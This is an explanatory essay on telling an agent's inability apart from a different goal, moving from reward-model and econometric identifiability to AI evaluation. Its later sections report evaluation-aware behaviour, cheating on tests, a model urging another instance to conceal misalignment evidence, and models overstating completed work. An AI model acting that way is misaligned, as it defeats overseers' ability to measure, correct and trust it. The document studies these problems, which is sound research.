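Developers of AI chatbots rely on a version of noisy rationality when they train models on human preferences. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model*, which scores each response, so that differences in score predict people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is noisy rationality with the same level of rationality assumed in every comparison. If people choose two responses about equally often, the formula implies that the responses are about equally good.

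Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also be evenly split because they haven't noticed the difference. One answer may contain a subtle error that takes ten minutes to find, while fluency, length and confidence are obvious at a glance. Xing therefore writes the log odds of choosing a response as

default + attention × value gap.

The value gap is the difference in value the person would see between the responses if they considered everything relevant and applied the standard the developer wants them to use. Attention measures how much of that difference affects the choice. The default covers influences that don't depend on the gap, such as the order of the responses or a liking for a familiar format.

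Suppose attention is 1 and 73 percent of people prefer the first response, so the log odds are 1. If there is no default, the first response is better by 1. If there is a default of 2 in its favor, the first response is worse by 1, because 2 − 1 = 1. The same labels fit both accounts, and collecting more of them will only confirm the 73 percent figure. Xing proves that for any values of the responses and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults fits the data. This is the same problem as separating a planner from a reward function, with attention and defaults in place of the planner.

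If we could rule out defaults, the majority would at least prefer the better response in each pair. But even then, a standard reward model can get the ranking wrong. Suppose three responses A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time, because C's faults are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B scores higher than A because it beats C by a much wider margin. Ranking the responses by how many majorities they win would give the right order.

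No set of scores can reproduce these percentages. If each response has a single score, the log odds for A over C must equal the log odds for A over B plus those for B over C. Here the log odds for A over C are 0.4, while the other two add up to 2.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The inconsistencies accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and more than 3.5 percent only one time in twenty.

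So one score per model probably can't explain these votes exactly, although the best scores came very close. The evidence for limited attention is weaker. The votes combine many people and many kinds of prompts, and as Xing acknowledges, this could produce inconsistencies even if everyone paid full attention. The effect was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. Even consistent votes wouldn't show that the scores are right. For example, if people give every concise answer the same bonus, it becomes part of the answer's score and creates no inconsistency.

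Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose one response is better than the other by 1, there are no defaults, and we know how attentive people are. To identify the better response with at most a 5 percent chance of error, we need at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is 0, no number of labels is enough. Giving people more time or pointing out what to check may therefore help a developer more than doubling the number of labels.

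Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an earlier experiment, 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the researchers knew how much closer it was each time. Participants' choices indicated which bar was closer but gave almost no information about how much closer. Their response times gave some, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'.

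This would help measure how large a difference people perceive, but I am less sure it would reveal the differences they miss. The angles were in plain view, whereas someone who overlooks an error in a chatbot's answer may see a real tie and take as long to choose as they would if the answers were equally good. Pointing out the error and asking again would be a more direct test. If an even split then becomes a clear majority, the two answers were not equally good by the standard the developer had in mind.

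## Mistaken beliefs as a third unknown

Someone who compares two chatbot answers and overlooks an error in one may want accurate answers and be fully able to compare them, but they have a false belief about that answer. In the fork example, we have so far assumed that the agent knows the reward on each path, which rules out this kind of mistake.

Suppose the agent has reward function R, looks two steps ahead and never miscalculates, but believes B's second payment arrives with probability 0.2. In fact it always arrives. The agent expects 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 from B, which is less than the 0.3 from A, so it takes A. It would do the same if it believed the probability was anything below one third.

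| Why the agent takes A | What it loses by its own standards | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| It has R and looks one step ahead | 0.6 | Better planning |
| It has R' and looks two steps ahead | Nothing | Leaving it alone |
| It has R, looks two steps ahead and doubts that B pays | 0.6 | The news that B always pays |

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes the agent's beliefs, because it covers everything that turns a reward function into a policy. Treating beliefs separately therefore doesn't weaken their theorem. It is still useful because we can compare beliefs with the facts, and a helper can correct a false belief without changing what the agent wants or how it plans.

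A noisily rational agent with this belief and λ = 0.1 takes B about 23 percent of the time. An observer who knows λ, and knows that A is worth 0.3, can work out that B is worth 0.18 to the agent. But this figure is a product:

discount factor × believed probability × reward = 0.18.

The agent may doubt the payment (1 × 0.2 × 0.9), care little about the future (0.2 × 1 × 0.9), or only weakly want what B offers (1 × 1 × 0.18). The product is 0.18 in each case, so the agent would take B equally often, and observing more of its choices only makes the estimate of 0.18 more precise.

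### What economists assume about beliefs

Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of econometrics that models people who choose repeatedly among a few options, such as keeping a car or replacing it. It assumes that they maximize their expected total reward, given a discount factor β, a reward function r, and beliefs p about how each action affects what happens next. Rawat and Rust write this as

π = f(β, r, p),

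and ask whether we can run f backwards from the policy to the three things that produced it. They credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that we can't without further restrictions.

With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy supplies only 10 independent numbers from which to infer 201 unknowns: 20 for the reward function, 1 for the discount factor, and 180 for the beliefs. The beliefs need 180 because the agent must assign probabilities to 10 possible next states for each of the 20 state-action pairs, and the last probability follows from the other nine.

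As with any noisily rational agent, the policy reveals only the differences between the values of the actions, so the observer needs further assumptions to infer the rewards. The classical result, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar, is that if the observer knows the discount factor, the beliefs, the distribution of the noise, and the reward of one designated action in each state, the policy determines all the other rewards. As we have already seen, a wrong guess about the designated action's reward can lead to errors in the others.

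Economists usually assume that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that the probabilities they believe match the true ones. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from records of what actually happened. At the fork, B's payment always arrives, so the observer gives it a probability of 1 and infers a reward of 0.18 instead of 0.9. This fits the agent's behavior perfectly. If the agent then learns that B always pays, the observer's model predicts no change, since the observer already assumed the payment was certain. But the agent goes from taking B 23 percent of the time to taking it nearly always.

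Some newer methods infer rewards directly from recorded sequences of states and actions, without estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the person expected to happen next.

Some predictions don't depend on how we divide up the 0.18. If someone lowers A's payment to 0.1 and the agent knows it, all three agents will take B about 69 percent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies whole classes of such predictions. The division does matter for predictions about changes that affect only one part of the product. Guaranteeing B's payment changes the behavior of the agent that doubts it, and paying it immediately changes the behavior of the impatient one.

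Even the noise has more than one interpretation. In dynamic discrete choice, it represents temporary reasons that the agent knows and the observer doesn't, so when the agent takes B, B really is better for it. In the corresponding branch of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for behaving randomly. Kang proves that the two models produce exactly the same behavior, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. We could also treat the noise at the fork as error. The earlier agent with R' takes B 12 percent of the time. A helper who makes it always take A raises its average reward by about 0.024 if those choices are errors, but lowers it by about 0.013 if the agent had private reasons for them.

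### Experts with different planning horizons

Even if people's beliefs are correct, the discount factor and the rewards are still unknown. Rawat and Rust report that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both, but the paper they cite, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), supports a weaker claim. Its experts share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. For instance, doctors may agree on what is good for a patient on a ventilator but differ in how quickly they try to wean the patient off it.

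Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant if the observer knows them. Without that knowledge, a wrong pair may fit no reward function, or exactly one that isn't the true one. Adding experts helps because each adds more equations than unknowns.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated environments by trying every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, a reward function could reproduce all the policies only under the true combination. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that reproduced both policies, and about 40 percent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. A few sufficiently different experts may therefore be enough, but these simulations don't prove that in general.

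The fork is too simple for the method to work, however many experts there are, because each expert's choices reveal only the product of B's second reward and that expert's own discount factor. The method also needs the experts to have the same goal and correct beliefs. If one doctor weans patients slowly because she overestimates the danger of doing it quickly, the method can account for her mistake only by changing its estimates of the discount factors and the rewards.

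### When the goal is known

When we already know people's goal, we can infer what they believe instead of assuming that their beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assign the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this approach to investigate why elite players serve less effectively than they could.

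A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body. From match records, the researchers estimated how often each kind of serve lands in and how often the server then wins the rally. They let both rates vary with the score and the directions of the previous two first serves, and calculated the best direction for every situation. Serving in those directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, as long as Djokovic kept returning serves the way he does now. A small increase in the share of points won produces a larger increase in the share of games won. A server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 percent wins 62.3 percent of games.

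The players might fall short because they don't plan far enough ahead, or because they are wrong about which serves work. Anderson and colleagues compared three models of the server and, for each one, estimated the beliefs that best explained the player's choices.

| What the server tries to win | How the model did |
|---|---|
| The current serve, ignoring the chance of a second one | Usually rejected, because players serve differently on first and second serves |
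| The current point, taking the second serve into account | Usually the best fit |
| The whole service game | Nearly always rejected, because it required beliefs that were too pessimistic |

Given the beliefs that this model assigned to the players, a server who considered only the current point would have gained almost nothing by planning the whole game. One reason, from earlier work, is that if winning a point is always better than losing it, the strategy that wins the most points also wins the most games. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the poor choices mainly to players' false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than to an inability to optimize.

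The researchers needed assumptions beyond the goal to reach this conclusion. An unrestricted description of one server facing one receiver would need 4,536 numbers, far more than the data could support, so they used a simpler one with 44. They also rejected the model of the far-sighted server because its beliefs were too far from the facts. This applies the principle of charity, used earlier to choose among goals, to the choice among planners. It is sensible if professionals are roughly right about their own game, but the same test would have rejected a server who planned the whole game and really was that pessimistic.

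The goal may also be less simple than it looks. A player might accept a slightly worse serve now to keep the receiver guessing later in the match. The researchers partly address this by calculating mixed strategies, which are harder for a receiver to detect and which also raised the servers' chances significantly. According to Rawat and Rust, little work has tried to distinguish an inability to optimize from irrational beliefs. They cite one other case, a set of laboratory experiments in which people chose badly because their beliefs departed from probability theory.

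### Inferring beliefs and goals together

We often know neither the goal nor the beliefs. Cognitive scientists have built models that infer both at once by treating a person as a planner who acts on beliefs that may be false. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and two co-authors that infers a person's rewards together with their cost of acquiring information.

Choices about information are useful here because they depend on beliefs differently from other choices. Suppose the agent at the fork can pay to find out in advance whether B's payment will arrive. If it has R and thinks the probability is 0.2, it expects a 20 percent chance of learning something that would raise its reward from 0.3 to 0.9, so it should pay up to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If it thinks the probability is 0.5 and the reward is 0.36, the information is worth only 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. An agent that is certain of a reward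 of 0.18 will pay nothing. We can therefore tell the three agents apart by how much they will pay for the information, even though they behave identically at the original fork.

This still requires assumptions about planning. An agent that looks only one step ahead may refuse to pay because it doesn't consider what it would do with the information. An agent that is wrongly certain that B never pays will also refuse, because it expects to learn nothing. Both then behave like an agent that doesn't want what B offers.

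### An optimal agent in a new setting

Bellot and colleagues consider an optimal AI whose goal we can measure and whose predictions are correct in the setting where we observe it. Even this AI can be unpredictable in a new setting, because two models of the world can match on everything that has happened so far but make different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened.

In their medical example, we can call the AI's two treatments the pill and the injection. The patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Only types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure at first, but the additional drug gives it to everyone. The table shows which treatments work for each type, without and with the drug, under two world models the AI might have.

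| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | Works without the drug (both models) | Works with the drug (model 1) | Works with the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Injection | Injection | Injection |
| 2 | Poor | Injection | Neither | Pill |
| 3 | Poor | Pill | Injection | Pill |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | Injection | Pill |
| Share helped by the pill | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
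| Share helped by the injection | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions, and the AI prefers the injection either way. With the drug, an AI with model 1 still prefers the injection, but one with model 2 switches to the pill. The models' predictions still match for types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change anything for patients whose blood pressure is already good. Their predictions differ for the other three types, which nobody has observed with good blood pressure.

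Suppose model 1 is true but the AI believes model 2. It will give patients on the drug a pill that helps 20 percent of them, when an injection would have helped 80 percent, because it still chooses the treatment it expects to help the most people. An observer who knows the true figures might wrongly conclude that the AI has become incompetent, or that it doesn't want these patients to recover.

Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* between two treatments as the difference in the benefit that the AI expects from them. The lowest possible gap between the injection and the pill comes from assuming the worst about the injection and the best about the pill. The injection works for types 1 and 4, so it helps at least 40 percent. The pill works for type 4 and might work for all three unobserved types, so it could help up to 80 percent. The gap is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4,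 which is the gap in model 2. For the gap between the pill and the injection, the pill helps at least 20 percent and the injection could help everyone, so the gap is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Model 1 doesn't reach this limit because the injection fails for type 2 in that model, but a third model in which the injection works for type 2 does reach it. Both limits are below zero, so the AI could prefer either treatment.

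Under their first theorem, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst result the observations allow for some alternative is still better than the best result they allow for that decision. This is more likely when the new condition was already common in the original setting. In the example, the injection works for everyone with good blood pressure and the pill works for half of them. If 90 percent of patients had good blood pressure originally, the injection would help at least 90 percent of patients on the drug. The pill could help at most 45 + 10 = 55 percent, so we would know that the AI won't choose it. With these success rates, we can rule out the pill only if more than two thirds of patients originally had good blood pressure. In the example, only 40 percent did.

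Observing the AI in several settings can also narrow the range, provided it predicts correctly in all of them. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, no amount of earlier behavior can rule out any decision. Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behavior even without a new setting. For example, any behavior is consistent with the AI believing that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different social group.

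These limits assume that we know the agent's goal exactly and that its beliefs about the original setting are perfect. Bellot and colleagues also calculate how relaxing each assumption affects the medical example.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, injection over pill | Lowest gap, pill over injection |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, correct beliefs about the original setting | −0.40 | −0.80 |
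| Known goal, beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Correct beliefs, goal only related to the one we measure | −0.64 | −0.82 |

The last row describes an AI that has developed its own idea of health during training. When the measured outcome is good, it also meets the AI's own standard at least 90 percent of the time. Imperfect planning also makes prediction harder. If the AI can't reliably tell two treatments apart unless one is better by some margin, we can rule out the worse one only when the guaranteed difference exceeds that margin.

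We have to get the 90 percent figure from a source other than the AI's choices. If we know nothing about how the AI's standard relates to ours, both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value. Its record of successful treatments in the original setting then gives us no reason to expect one choice over the other in the new setting.

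## When an AI agent fails, inability or a different goal

Bellot and colleagues' medical AI only had a false belief about a drug, but an observer could wrongly conclude that it was incompetent or indifferent to its patients. Whenever an AI agent falls short of what its developers wanted, they similarly have to work out whether it was unable to do better or was succeeding at a different goal.

Now let R be the reward function of the agent's principal. At the fork, the agent takes path A, so the principal gets 0.3 instead of the 0.9 that B would have given. If the agent has R and looks one step ahead, it is *aligned but limited*, because it shares its principal's goal but fails to see how to achieve it. If it has R' and looks two steps ahead, it is *misaligned but capable*, because it correctly works out that A is better under R'. Both agents take A every time, so their records at this fork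 are identical.

The two agents need different remedies, and the difference grows as they become more capable. Suppose another path, C, gives nothing for two steps, then −0.5 at the third step under R but 0.5 under R'. Neither agent looks far enough ahead to see this, so both still take A. A developer then gives each agent one more step of lookahead.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
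|---|---|---|
| Aligned but limited (R, one step) | Takes A, principal gets 0.3 | Takes B, principal gets 0.9 |
| Misaligned but capable (R', two steps) | Takes A, principal gets 0.3 | Takes C, principal gets −0.5 |

A developer who makes the opposite mistake, treating a limited agent as misaligned, may damage a goal that was right. Suppose the developer thinks the one-step agent undervalues B and adds a bonus of 0.4 for entering it. The agent now takes B, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and the problem seems solved. But when the agent later gains a second step of lookahead, it will value B at 1.3, which is B's worth to the principal, 0.9, plus the bonus. If A has meanwhile improved to 1.0, the agent will still choose B, although A is now better for the principal.

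### Reruns, copies and agents that recognize a test

An evaluator can usually return an AI agent to the same starting state and run it a thousand times, run copies side by side, and change one detail of the surroundings while holding everything else fixed. Someone studying a shopper sees each choice only once, and the shopper remembers the earlier ones. Amin and Singh's assumption that an experimenter could build any environment is much less far-fetched when the agent is software.

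These advantages solve some of the problems economists face. By rerunning an agent, an evaluator can measure how often it takes each action in a given state, without assuming that different people are alike or that one person stays the same from year to year. But reruns show only the policy, which is the same for both of our agents at the original fork. Control over the setting is more useful because the evaluator can vary the agent's resources, incentives or help in tests designed to separate the two readings.

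An agent that recognizes a test can take away much of this advantage. Suppose it takes B in tests and A elsewhere. If an evaluator runs it 1,000 times and always sees B, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance of A is below about 0.3 percent. But that bound applies only to the states the evaluator sampled. If the agent can tell those states from ordinary use, the bound doesn't limit how often it takes A in ordinary use.

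This is already a practical concern. In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. One copy's output is therefore not always independent evidence about another copy.

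METR found the model's cheating and concealment fairly overt, which gave it some reassurance that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. This seems right, but it makes a drop in observed bad conduct hard to interpret, since both better alignment and better hiding would produce it. METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release can't distinguish these cases, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

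### Skill that stops short of the goal

A well-known early case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still clearing the obstacles on the way. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps acting capably in a new setting but appears to pursue a different reward.

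During training, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" predicted the same moves, much as R and R' predict the same choice at the fork. Moving the coin provided the second environment, where the two goals predict different moves. The agents still jumped as well as before, so they seem to have been capably pursuing the wrong goal. If the new levels had merely confused them, they would probably have fallen into hazards.

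Even so, an agent might want coins but fail to recognize one that isn't next to the end wall. It would then have the right goal and a false belief. The definition allows for this by using the word "appears", which requires only that the goal describe the agent's behavior. The difference may hardly matter in such a small agent, because training it on levels with coins in many places would probably help in either case.

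A similar argument infers ability from skill on closely related tasks. Winning does not seem to be the goal of the chess program that resigns when it could mate in one. Reaching such positions against a good opponent requires spotting threats several moves ahead, so the program can surely find the last move.

The argument works only if the two tasks require the same ability. It seems clear to chess players that winning a game and reaching a position one move from winning do, but there is no general method for deciding when two tasks are similar enough. People are good at many things that look harder than the things they fail at, and computer programs can have an even stranger mix of strengths and weaknesses.

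Suppose the chess program's search scores a mate in two as 32,767 and a mate in one as 32,768. A separate routine resigns when the score is hopeless, but it stores the score in a format whose largest value is 32,767. A score of 32,768 wraps around to −32,768, so the program resigns when it has a mate in one. The program is aligned but limited, because it searches for wins and resigns these won games through an arithmetic error, yet its record looks like strong evidence of a different goal.

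So the program's skill rules out one kind of inability, the failure to find the mating move, but not others. It is still strong evidence that more search won't help, which is often what a developer needs to know first. A striking failure can be strong evidence that an agent doesn't share its principal's goal, but no success is equally strong evidence that it does. A program that always plays the mating move may want to win, to please whoever is watching, or to win only until it reaches some position that nobody has tried.

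### Does cheating count as success?

Evaluators often try to distinguish inability from a different goal by measuring ability first. If they knew what an agent could do, they could compare that with what it did and attribute the difference to its goals. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this is difficult.

METR's main measure is the *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another,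 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
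| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A hypothetical example shows how the three ways of counting cheating can produce such different figures. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It succeeds without cheating in 30, fails without cheating in 30, and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if we discard those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Ten-hour tasks are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third.

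Each ruling measures ability only if we assume something about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time. Discarding the attempts assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did on its other attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. (Discarding them also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.) Counting cheating as success assumes either that the model could have done all the work honestly or that finding a way to cheat is itself the ability we want to measure.

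That last choice depends on the goal we attribute to the model. Finding the hidden source code was a skilled move if the model was trying to pass the tests by any means, but a lapse if it was trying to do the task as set. So METR couldn't measure the model's ability first and infer its goal afterwards, because measuring ability already required deciding how to judge behavior that the two goals explain differently.

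Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the number is for. A company that wants to know how much usable work it would get should count it as failure, since it can't use the results. But for someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, doing so may badly understate the model's ability. METR relied on other evidence for its conclusion about danger. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, and METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

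A cheating attempt alone also does not show whether the model knew it was breaking the rules. METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may come from models misunderstanding what the task allowed.

### Overstated success and low effort

Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for a failure when the agent's report doesn't match its work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one AI safety researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems in their work.

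In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and allow interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had converted the program, the model said it hadn't.

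The reply, like the chess program's skill, is evidence of ability. The model could tell at once that its work was incomplete, so something other than an inability to recognize incomplete work must explain its report. The researcher saw this repeatedly. Another model set up some computers with a script that printed errors and reported that the job was done, but when asked, its answer showed that it had detected the errors. A third described several solutions without clearly mentioning that one of them was cheating, though it identified the cheating immediately when questioned.

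Redwood Research interprets all this as *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to prioritize making work look good over doing it well. It suspects the models have a collection of habits that training rewarded because graders couldn't easily tell good work from work that looked good. It doesn't attribute a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage to them. It also concedes that in many of its examples, it's unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is ability.

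The competing explanation is that the models mostly lack a skill. Noticing a flaw when asked about it is easier than remembering to look for one, because the question directs attention to the right place. A person who can find a mistake when told that a page contains one may still miss the same mistake in their own draft. An agent that doesn't check its work will also tend to report success by default, so nearly all its errors will make its work look better than it is, even if it isn't trying to impress anyone.

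Some of Redwood Research's own observations fit this reading. The problems are more common near the limits of what the models can do. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it neared the end of its *context window*, the amount of text it can work with at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Redwood Research thinks the larger window explains most of that improvement. One reader of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that Claude misbehaved mainly after setbacks, when it seemed to treat the task as impossible, and that praising incremental progress helped surprisingly well. Another noted that people in large organizations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their achievements. But those people often know what they are doing, so the comparison doesn't favor inability as the explanation.

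Two other observations are harder to explain by a lack of skill. When an AI reviewer told the model that it had skipped part of a task, the model sometimes answered that it was short of time, although there was no time limit. The reviewer had already pointed out the omission, so the model didn't need to notice it by itself. Redwood Research also cites a result for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. Inability doesn't explain the cheating, because the model could easily have reported that it had failed.

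I think Redwood Research's reading is better for these two cases, while the evidence is roughly balanced for simple omissions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "misaligned". An AI company employee who replied to the essay argued that current models don't scheme or persistently pursue harmful goals across many contexts, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Redwood Research largely agrees. A model's habit of claiming success can be described as a goal of appearing successful or as a flaw in how the model pursues its principal's goal. If the model contains no separate planner and reward function, neither description has to be the true one, but a developer must still choose between teaching the model to check its work and no longer rewarding it for looking good.

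The computer scientist Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, distinguishes between an AI that doesn't try very hard and one that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes. Dai suggests that the innocent mistakes may be the more serious problem for safety research. People can notice low effort even on fairly easy tasks. If developers fixed it, they might be left with AIs that seem well aligned but give wrong answers that look right to everyone, including the AIs themselves. Evaluators should therefore be careful about concluding that an AI's work is reliable just because it no longer shows signs of a different goal.

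### Systematic and random errors

The researcher's evidence consists of individual cases, picked out by someone who was annoyed by them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a statistical approach that makes good use of reruns. If an agent fails in the same way every time, they reasoned, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time is probably just a mess. They divided each model's errors accordingly:

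error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and approaches 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and 500 programming tasks. For most tests, they ran each model at least 30 times per question. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more thought, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in the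 longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, while accuracy was similar.

Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

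The programming tests show what the measure can and can't detect. A model gets 1 for passing a unit test, which is a small automatic check of its code, and 0 for failing it. Suppose it passes one such test in a share p of its runs. Then its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

For a single test, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate. A model that sabotages its code in the same way in half of its runs gets 0.5, and so does a model that fails half of its runs with a different slip each time. With several tests, it is an average of their pass rates, with more weight on the tests that the model fails more often. The measure is more informative on multiple-choice questions, where it distinguishes a model that keeps picking the same wrong answer from one whose wrong answers vary.

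Even a perfect record of which wrong answer an agent gives can't separate our two agents at the fork. If B is the correct choice, the one-step agent with R and the two-step agent with R' are both wrong in every run, so both have an error-incoherence of 0. RobertM makes the general point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to do something else.

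RobertM's example is an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues trained small neural networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to suggest that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. He replies that the smaller networks were consistently bad at reaching the right point, rather than aiming at a different one.

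Splitting error into bias and variance also requires a target, because the systematic share of error is undefined until someone decides what counts as an error. Hägele and colleagues state this, and chose tasks with clear right answers for that reason. At the fork, an agent that always takes A has no error if the target is A and the largest possible error if the target is B. Variance alone can be measured without a target. For open-ended safety questions with no single correct answer, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread, without calculating bias.

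Here the target comes from the principal, which is reasonable for measuring how well an agent serves its principal but doesn't reveal the agent's own goal. Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias further, into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. This would help a developer find out whether the objective was at fault. However, the one-step agent's short planning horizon and a learned preference for A would both still count as departures from the objective.

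*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer runs would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. RobertM adds that a share of error does not measure total error, so a model that almost never fails could still be highly "incoherent". One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the study measured only whether errors are consistent across samples. The summary by Hägele and colleagues now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes the effect of a model's intelligence as inconsistent.

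A reader defended the underlying idea in the comments on RobertM's essay. A very capable agent with the wrong goal usually knows which action serves that goal best, so it should take that action every time, as the CoinRun agents kept running to the right. Errors that vary from run to run are therefore evidence that the agent is not of this kind. I think this argument is sound, but it makes the measure useful only when failures are inconsistent, because consistent failure fits both a wrong goal and a lack of ability.

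An agent whose failures look random may still have a different goal. Another reader noted that the best strategy in many games is to act unpredictably, so a highly capable agent may vary its moves on purpose. And if an agent behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the evaluator will see only its unintentional mistakes, which may well be random.

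## Tests that vary resources, incentives and help

An evaluator who has only a record of an agent's failures can often learn more by changing the conditions and running the agent again. At the fork, the evaluator could try three changes, one at a time: let the agent look two steps ahead, add a bonus of 0.3 to B's second payment, or tell the agent truthfully that this payment always arrives. All five agents in the table take A before any change.

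| Agent | Two steps of lookahead | Bonus on B's second payment | News that B always pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, looks one step ahead for lack of resources | B | A | A |
| R', looks two steps ahead | A | B | A |
| R, looks two steps ahead, thinks B pays with probability 0.2 | A | A | B |
| R, looks one step ahead whatever its resources | A | A | A |
| −R with a reversed planner, looks one step ahead for lack of resources | B | A | A |

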